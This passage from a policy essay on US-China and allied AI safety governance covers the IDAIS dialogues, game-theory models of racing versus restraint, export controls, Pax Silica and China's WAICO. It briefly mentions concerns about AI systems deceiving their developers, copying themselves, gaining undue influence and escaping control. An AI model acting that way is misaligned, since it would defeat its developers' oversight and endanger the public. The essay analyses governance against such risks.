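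Later meetings added to this outline. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it whichever country provides it, and proposed international agreements on preparing for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on AI systems that deceive their developers and asked for an international body to coordinate standards, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. In London, they turned to criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already regard as enemies. They recommended that governments and developers agree on the levels of cyber ability at which an AI system must be tested and its release delayed, and put this in a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises.

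Two other documents support parts of this case without endorsing all of it. The Singapore Consensus came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. Casper and Mindermann describe "areas of mutual interest", such as thresholds of unacceptable risk, in which competitors lose little by working together, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. But the meeting's participants agreed on priorities for technical research and left policy out, so their consensus is not evidence that they all want common rules.

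The International AI Safety Report has an even more limited purpose. Bengio and colleagues explain that the governments at Bletchley, including China's, commissioned it to give them a shared account of the evidence. Its contributors make no policy recommendations. The report is still useful to negotiators, because two governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on a rule against it.

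### When restraint pays

Even if both governments accept that the danger is real, each may prefer to race, as a simple game illustrates. The United States and China each choose either to restrain, by testing their models and holding back those that fail, or to race, by skipping these steps. Each country has an invented score for each outcome that combines safety, wealth and power. The first number in each cell is the American score and the second is the Chinese one.

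| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both. But a country that restrains alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain. The expected American scores are:

Restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

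Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint scores at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If Washington thinks there is an even chance that China will show restraint, racing scores 2.5 and restraint 2. At 80%, restraint scores 3.2 and racing 2.8. The same calculation applies in Beijing, so each government must think the other is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint. Each must also believe that the other has this confidence, because a rival that expects to be cheated will race.

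Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. It has two outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both are stable because neither country gains by switching on its own.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain a lasting military advantage. The expected score for racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, while restraint still scores 4*p*. Racing is therefore better by 2 − *p*, which is at least one point because *p* cannot exceed 1. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would score 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. This second game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had held back.

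Much of the dispute over including China is therefore about which game the two countries are playing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that they face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. They reason that a race makes sense only if the technology would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of and the most likely to provoke an attack by the losing side. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that the countries are in the same kind of game, partly because it assigns a higher value to mutual restraint, arguing that cooperation may reduce the risk of war.

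One of Katzke and Futerman's examples suggests how much trust might be necessary. In it, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers a dominant China as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% one. On these assumptions, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too, well above the two-thirds in the first table.

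Roussel and colleagues argue that which game applies depends on several conditions, above all how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do. If they expect little harm, both race. As the harm they expect increases, the situation can become a trust dilemma, and if they expect extreme harm, each would stop whatever the other did. Two countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level, which is discouraging because Chinese models are close behind American ones. The researchers believe that fear of AI is growing, but they rely largely on open letters and polls, many of them American, which are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Washington think. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

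A common minimum requires less than a ban. A country that ignored it would gain perhaps a few weeks on a rival that tested its models properly, so the reward for racing alone should be smaller than under a ban, which should make the first table more realistic. The benefit of mutual restraint would also be smaller, because testing reduces the danger less than a ban would.

### What talks can change

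Dialogue mainly changes beliefs. Scientists who explain how their laboratories test models give the other side some evidence about *p*, and a public promise adds a little more, because a government that breaks it loses credibility. Talks can also correct mistaken scores. A government that scores racing alone at 5 because it underestimates the risk of an accident may learn that the true score is 3.

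If a lone racer really would score 5, better conversation will not help, and governments would have to change the payoffs. One way is the market penalty that IDAIS proposed in Beijing, which scientists can design but only governments can impose. If lost sales abroad took two points from a lone racer, its score would fall from 5 to 3, and restraint would again be the better choice at a probability of two-thirds.

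Better defences could also help. Suppose that stronger hospitals and computer networks raised the score of a country that restrained alone from 0 to 1. In the first game, restraint would then score at least as well as racing if the other country had at least a one-half probability of restraining, because 4*p* + (1 − *p*) ≥ 2 + *p* when *p* ≥ 1/2. This works only if the defences help a country that restrains alone more than they help two racing countries. If they also raised the score for mutual racing from 2 to 3, the necessary probability would return to two-thirds.

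Real governments also choose repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when the risk is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its newest model for longer can build a bigger lead before its competitor reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to the United States and China. If so, early information about unreleased models would be more valuable than another declaration of shared concern, though governments would still need a way to check that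 information.

Cooperation can also strengthen the incentive to race. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint safety research may make models more capable, help the weaker side catch up, reveal secrets or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw. Testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons is especially sensitive because it involves information about the weapons themselves. They consider shared protocols and verification methods more suitable for cooperation. They also distinguish collaboration, in which countries work together, from coordination, in which each pursues the same goal separately. A common minimum needs mostly coordination. Each country could adopt the same limit on how much AI models may help with weapons and run its own secret tests, although its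 rival would then have less reason to believe the results.

Rivals have cooperated in this limited way before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed it, and because the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

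### Shared words and different aims

Critics doubt that Chinese and Western participants mean the same thing by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for "secure and controllable" AI can cover China's content rules as well as human control of AI. Governments also have priorities other than safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in consultations for the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI to put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

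In his interview, Xue insists that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI. He also praises Xi Jinping's foresight and sees little reason to expect more from the United States at present. An American official could share Xue's concern about control and still suspect that he raised it to promote Chinese leadership.

Advocates can answer that countries can agree to forbid certain actions without sharing motives. This answer works better for some of the Beijing red lines than for others. Testers can give an AI agent the chance to copy itself to another computer and see whether it does. Deciding when an agent has "unduly" increased its influence would be much harder, and two governments could endorse that line but apply it to quite different behaviour. Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile,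 so that neither side has to rely on goodwill. Dong accepts that politics will still affect where governments draw the lines. The objection is therefore strong against general declarations but weaker against a short list of actions with agreed tests.

### Experts who cannot bind their governments

The scientists in these dialogues have no authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part as individuals. They included staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and a Chinese state research academy, but nobody from the US government.

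Some of the Chinese participants and their colleagues do have access to senior officials. IDAIS members presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them in 2024, and the organisers reported an enthusiastic response. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned a few months later that self-improving AI could escape control, according to the *Special Edition* of a newsletter on AI safety in China. Official language is now also close to the scientists'. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, from the Shanghai meeting in July, calls on countries to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

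It is hard to tell how much of this the dialogues caused. China's leaders may have reached the same view on their own, or may like the wording because it requires little of them. More than two years after officials welcomed the Beijing list, Chinese regulators still do not require developers to test for most of the dangers on it.

Supporters often cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influence on several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The magazine has an interest in the comparison, since its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Pugwash is good evidence that unofficial talks can prepare ideas for governments to use, but the treaties came only once governments wanted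 them.

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know most about the newest risks, while governments have the power to act on them. To narrow it, Xiao proposes regular meetings of technical experts, in third countries if necessary, and named officials on each side whom the other can contact in an AI emergency. Both governments would also need to avoid new sanctions just before they talk. Xiao criticizes Washington, but also Beijing for asking for serious technical discussions when, by September 2026, it had not publicly said what it wanted from them.

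## The case for agreement among allies first

Others would have countries that have similar laws and trust one another agree on common rules first, without waiting for Beijing to say what it wants, and then deal with China from a position of strength. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a detailed version of this approach. Allied AI safety institutes would learn to test models together, and their network would grow into an international agency that checks each country's rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear programmes. A country whose rules failed the check could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the project's five phases.

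### Secrets, speed and market size

Some safety tests are dangerous to share. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs questions and correct answers, and the answers may describe the steps where most novices fail. Publishing them would help people trying to make such weapons. Developers could also train their models on the answers, and the scores would then mean little. Canada's AI safety institute therefore favours disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute.

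The Canadian argument is about what to publish, but it also supports working with a small group of partners, who could see details too dangerous to make public. American and British intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the 1940s and have procedures for doing so, whereas the United States has no such arrangement with China.

Small groups also have fewer relationships to build. If every regulator had to trust every other one before accepting its tests, a group of ten would need 45 relationships (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and the 193 members of the UN would need 18,528. The American and British governments, which had only one to build, agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would develop tests together. By that autumn the two institutes had jointly tested a new Anthropic model before its release.

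A large joint market could then spread the allies' rules. A Chinese company that wanted customers in America, Europe and Japan would have to meet those rules even if Beijing opposed them, and might find it cheaper to build one version for everyone. Together, the allies would also be a much larger negotiating partner than any one of them alone, which by the OECD's reasoning makes agreement easier. A joint market would do less to spread the rules to open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away loses little revenue when a foreign regulator closes a market.

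### How much of a lead the allies have

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have about 10%. Allies therefore add little to the American share, but they matter more for their control over how chips are made. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, is one of those few companies in the AI supply chain.

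A rough calculation suggests how much time a fivefold advantage is worth. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and considers a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. That is a 10,000-fold increase in seven years:

Growth per year: 10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7

Time to grow fivefold: ln 5 ÷ ln 3.7 ≈ 1.2 years

If China's largest training runs were a fifth the size of America's, they would be about 15 months behind. The Singapore Consensus estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only 3 to 12 months behind. The gap in computing power probably overstates America's lead because Chinese developers can also catch up through better algorithms, distillation and chips rented abroad.

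Developers with even a three-month lead could give outside evaluators the roughly four weeks that the EU's Code recommends and still release first. While the lead lasted, allies could therefore adopt a strict minimum standard without China's agreement and avoid the disadvantage that opponents of one-sided restraint fear.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a stronger claim for the US lead in AI. In June 2026 he said that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The two governments had agreed to formal discussions a month earlier, which fits his claim. But the United States had also been ahead in years when they talked less, so the lead alone doesn't explain the timing. China's foreign ministry gave a different reason, that the two leading AI powers need to work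 together. The Cold War is also a counterexample, because the Soviet Union signed its first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States.

Bessent also weakens his argument by saying that the biggest risk of AI is China getting ahead, above safety and job losses. A government that believes this will be reluctant to trade any of its lead for safety rules, so China has less reason to expect a bargain.

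### The G7's reporting framework

The allies' oldest joint arrangement is the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 leaders launched it in May 2023 and issued principles and a code of conduct for developers on 30 October that year, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy group CAIDP. Five months is fast for seven governments and the EU to reach agreement, but the code was voluntary.

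Since February 2025, companies have been able to show how they apply the code by answering a common set of questions. The OECD (2026), which runs this reporting framework, launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. The new version has different questions for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI. It also covers AI agents and is simpler for small firms to complete.

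More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list, though organisations can submit a report at any time. The framework makes companies' practices easier to compare, but it sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer could meet all its requirements by accurately reporting weak ones.

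Political support for the process is uneven. On 29 May, the G7 digital ministers praised the new version and promised to talk with the safety institutes about making risk assessments comparable (G7, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their summit in Évian, as Tanner and colleagues observed.

### The network of institutes

Government testers have their own group, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not one of its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

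In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American institute intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026), so the members still compete as nations despite trusting one another.

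The network's members have run joint tests, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul after completing their first guidance for independent evaluators. AISI says the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep adequate records. Interoperability needs this groundwork. But the network cannot make a developer submit a model or a government act on a bad result. Its membership may also be too wide for the most sensitive work, since the United States probably wouldn't share a classified weapons test with all nine other members.

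### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has more economic weight and much less to do with safety. The US State Department coordinates the partnership, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other AI inputs. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, brought the total to 24 at a summit in June 2026. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Canada, which belongs to both the G7 and the network of institutes, is not among them.

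Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology, from chips to frontier models. The declaration does not require them to test models or report accidents. At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "a pro-growth regulatory environment" and possible joint exports of AI technology. A partnership like this could give its members bargaining power over China, but they have not agreed on any safety rules to bargain for.

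On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed alongside Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories agreed on common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and planned five working groups, but took on no treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

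Even sympathetic observers have doubts about Pax Silica. Several participants in the July dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised questioned what it offers without a public framework or roadmap. Its first grants range from $1 million to $50 million, and its first project is a pilot to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best placed of its kind.

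### What the export controls restrict

Export controls are the part of this approach that already has legal force. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. The aim is to preserve the American lead and keep the chips out of military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences, and by December 2026 a Chinese AI company had these options:

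| What the company tries | How American rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Buy a chip more advanced than Nvidia's H200 | No licence in practice |
| Buy an H200, a second-tier chip, or a weaker one | Licence possible after case-by-case review |
| Buy advanced chips for a subsidiary in another country | Licence still required, because the parent company is Chinese |
| Rent advanced chips in someone else's data centre abroad | The new rule of November 2026 restricts this |

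The H200 limit is looser than the policy it replaced. Until January 2026, the default was to refuse licences for such chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). President Trump had announced the change a month earlier in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The government collects this share through a tariff as the chips pass through the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Washington thus used access to chips as a bargaining asset and obtained money in return.

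The requirement for subsidiaries dates from November 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, after the government had stopped enforcing parts of a later rule, which might have led some exporters to assume otherwise.

A Chinese developer could avoid the limits on chip shipments by leaving the chips in a third country and using them over the internet. The rule of 16 November 2026 (the official announcement is dated 15 November) extends the controls to such arrangements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Starting in mid-February 2027, after a 90-day delay, suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted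 countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences for five additional countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The Treasury, under Bessent, and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Bureau issued it. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how tightly to restrict chips, according to AsiaOne, so the United States has struggled to settle even its own position.

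These controls depend mainly on how powerful a chip is and where its user has its headquarters. Testing its models for weapons risks would not get a Chinese company access to a better chip, and neither would a Chinese law requiring such tests. The controls may slow Chinese developers down but give them no reason to accept a common minimum. Under Belfield's plan, access would instead depend on a country's safety rules, so China could in principle qualify.

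### Chinese chips and rival blocs

Critics argue that the controls encourage China to replace the chips it cannot buy. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a reply to the San Francisco Declaration in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that the controls sped up the growth of China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position there. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Bessent's remarks partly support it. According to AsiaOne, he said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

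Bessent added that those chips were probably many years behind. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the controls, so it would have tried to replace American suppliers anyway. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent while denying China some of the best equipment. The weak orders matter more to the argument from leverage than their cause does. An offer of chips is worth less to a government that would rather do without them, and its value will keep falling as Chinese chips improve, so if the allies want to trade chips for safety rules, they have a reason to make the offer early.

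The November rule came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test US-China relations. The leaders still reached their understanding on military AI, so new restrictions do not rule out a narrow agreement.

Starting with an agreement among allies could also entrench rival blocs. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July dialogue warned that Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization might together deepen the division into two blocs, and thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. If each side's companies build their products around different test methods or incident forms, merging these later will be harder. The allies could reduce this risk by publishing the methods that are safe to share and by stating what a country must do to join.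 Pax Silica's declaration refers to "trusted partners" but doesn't explain how a country becomes one.

Many governments may refuse to choose a bloc. Science and Technology Daily cites a September 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which found that many middle powers were joining everything. That would keep some links between the blocs open but weaken the allies' hope that other countries will adopt their terms.

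### Allies who disagree

Despite similar legal systems and a long history of cooperation, the United States and the EU differ on whether rules for frontier AI should be binding. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The allies could therefore agree on minimum rules only if the United States accepted duties it has rejected or the EU treated voluntary promises as equivalent to law.

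The allies also worry about depending on the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as contributing to the EU's technological sovereignty, and mentions a new package of measures to strengthen European chip supplies. Europe has some bargaining power through ASML, but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive European semiconductor policy weakens that power.

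In May, the G7 ministers promised talks on comparable risk assessments. These talks are a modest way to avoid the dispute, because governments can share a method of measuring risk without agreeing on what the law should require. France was to begin the talks during its G7 presidency, which passes to the United States in 2027.

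## China's case for governance through the UN and a new organisation

China objects to rules that American allies write among themselves, because most of the world's governments would be left out. It proposes that every country should have a say in the rules for AI, govern AI under its own laws and get access to the technology. China wants the United Nations to lead this work. In July 2026, China also brought 28 other countries together in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

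### Equality, sovereignty and development

Many countries are in fact left out of international AI initiatives outside the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven of these initiatives and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Those 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, make up 61% of the UN's 193 members. China gains influence by speaking for them, but they are left out whatever its motives are.

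China's proposals call for respect for national sovereignty, meaning that a company offering AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries where it has users, and that no government should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs. This would help a small country deal with a foreign company that ignores its courts. It would also help a government that censors political speech, because foreign chatbots would have to follow its rules.

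A sovereign state can accept common rules by treaty, as China did when it joined the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. But sovereignty also means that no country is bound without its consent, so a government could refuse a common minimum standard, and its developers could go on endangering people in other countries.

One remedy is to penalise countries that refuse, but China is wary of penalties because it suspects that rivals would use safety rules to hold back its technology. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sets out this concern in *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an article for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xiao argues that governance should not become a tool of "technological containment" and counts export controls on chips among the causes of new digital divides. (Xiao also lists laws that require companies to keep data at home, and China has such laws itself.)

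The suspicion has some basis, given that the US Treasury Secretary considers China getting ahead a bigger AI risk than safety. Belfield's plan to tie chip exports to safety rules would probably look like containment to Beijing. Yet Chinese scientists signed the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines, which also proposed denying market access to countries that failed an audit. China officially objects to "unilateral" coercion, so it could consistently accept a penalty that all parties had agreed on. However, neither its 2023 initiative nor its 2025 action plan proposes such a penalty.

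The development argument is that poorer countries have more urgent needs than rules for frontier AI. Xiao points to healthcare, farming and disaster prevention, and wants international cooperation to expand access to these benefits as well as manage risks. Helping poorer countries with AI can also improve safety. A regulator with no trained staff or computers cannot test a model, so a common minimum standard would go unenforced in its country. The help improves safety only if some of it goes to testing and enforcement. A course on using AI to forecast crop yields may be valuable, but it does not prepare anyone to check a model for dangerous abilities.

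### From principles to an action plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China submitted the text again in November 2025, to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development as *Contribution by China* (2025), so it evidently still regards the initiative as the basis of its policy.

The initiative is a short statement of principles that gives development and security equal weight. It says all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, asks for a stronger voice for developing countries and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing to depend on the level of risk, but it sets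 no thresholds or deadlines.

China next raised the question of access to AI at the UN General Assembly. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. Less than four months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The two governments could support each other's resolutions fairly easily because both were non-binding and excluded military uses.

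The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xiao describes it as a move from broad principles to practical cooperation on skills, technical exchanges and standards. Its safety section covers several of the safeguards that governments would need to share, including risk assessments, a system for testing models, and ways to exchange information about threats and respond to emergencies. But the plan addresses "all parties" and gives no government or company a specific task or deadline.

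At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

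### The UN panel and dialogue

A month later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a resolution that set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

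The panel concluded that the divide between countries comes from differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to AI products. That capacity depends on computing power, skills and public institutions. This finding supports China's development argument. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence of a danger may act too late, which is a reason not to postpone safety rules until every country has caught up.

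The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. The main sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

Before the session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

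The most likely explanation is that most UN members have no frontier developers and expect to use AI built elsewhere. For them, being left behind is a more immediate problem than loss of control. The ranking is limited evidence, because submissions were voluntary and a government that puts capacity-building first may still want strict safety rules. But it helps explain the appeal of China's programme, and it suggests that a safety agreement would attract more governments if it came with training and access to computing.

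Governments have an equal voice at the UN but not equal power over AI. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers but only two of the 193 UN seats. The other 191 countries could agree on a rule and still be unable to apply it to the leading developers in those developers' home countries. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to Geneva, where she stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

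Several participants in the Brookings dialogue later that month thought Geneva had given poorer countries their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies.

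The UN also has little time. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Secretary-General António Guterres, who has promoted both, leaves office at the end of 2026.

### Purposes and members of WAICO

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purposes are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

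Three days later, the state news agency Xinhua described the organisation's three priorities (Sun and Zhou, *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work*, 2026). WAICO will help developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will match countries' needs with suppliers and encourage open-source AI. It will also support the UN's work, including the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Safety is one of the organisation's founding purposes but is not among these priorities.

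The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

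Signing the agreement is only the first step in joining WAICO. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision that Beijing Daily (2026) reprinted, and the foreign ministry says China was the first country to do so. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* that Russia's government accepted it later that month. WAICO was still being set up in November.

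Sun and Zhou report that the agreement covers the organisation's structure and decision-making, but neither they nor the foreign ministry explain which bodies it has or how members vote. With 38 members, 20 could adopt a standard by simple majority and 26 by a two-thirds majority. Under a consensus rule, any one country could block it. Xinhua mentions sovereign equality and consultation, which would fit either consensus or one vote per country. Even with equal votes, China might have more influence than other members because it hosts the organisation and is by far its strongest AI power.

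### Whether WAICO can set safety standards

WAICO can probably help write voluntary standards. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems interoperable, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in Russia and neighbouring countries. But "technical standards" could include both a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks and a data format with no bearing on safety.

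Nothing in the official accounts suggests that WAICO could force a member to apply a standard. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, but do not say who would decide which are necessary. Governments could disagree about whether compulsory tests are necessary, depending on whether they are more concerned with safety or with catching up.

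The new organisation's planned functions are closest to interoperability. Xiao also calls for more interoperability and warns against every country writing "an entirely separate rulebook". Interoperability fits well with China's emphasis on sovereignty. A common minimum would fit less well, because members would have to give up the freedom to set weaker rules.

The three bodies compare as follows in December 2026.

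| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts | All 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society | 38 founding countries |
| Main work | Assessing evidence | Discussion between governments and others | Training, technology cooperation and technical standards |
| Safety role | Reports on risks without recommending policies | One of four main themes | A founding purpose, with no announced tests or thresholds |
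| Power to bind countries | None | None | None announced |
| Progress | First report published | One session held, one to come | Being set up |

A voluntary WAICO standard could still affect non-member countries. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier, and people in many countries download their models. If China wrote a WAICO test for weapons-related abilities into its own law, users in non-member countries would benefit too. But China would decide whether to do this, and it could adopt such a test without WAICO.

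### A rival to the UN

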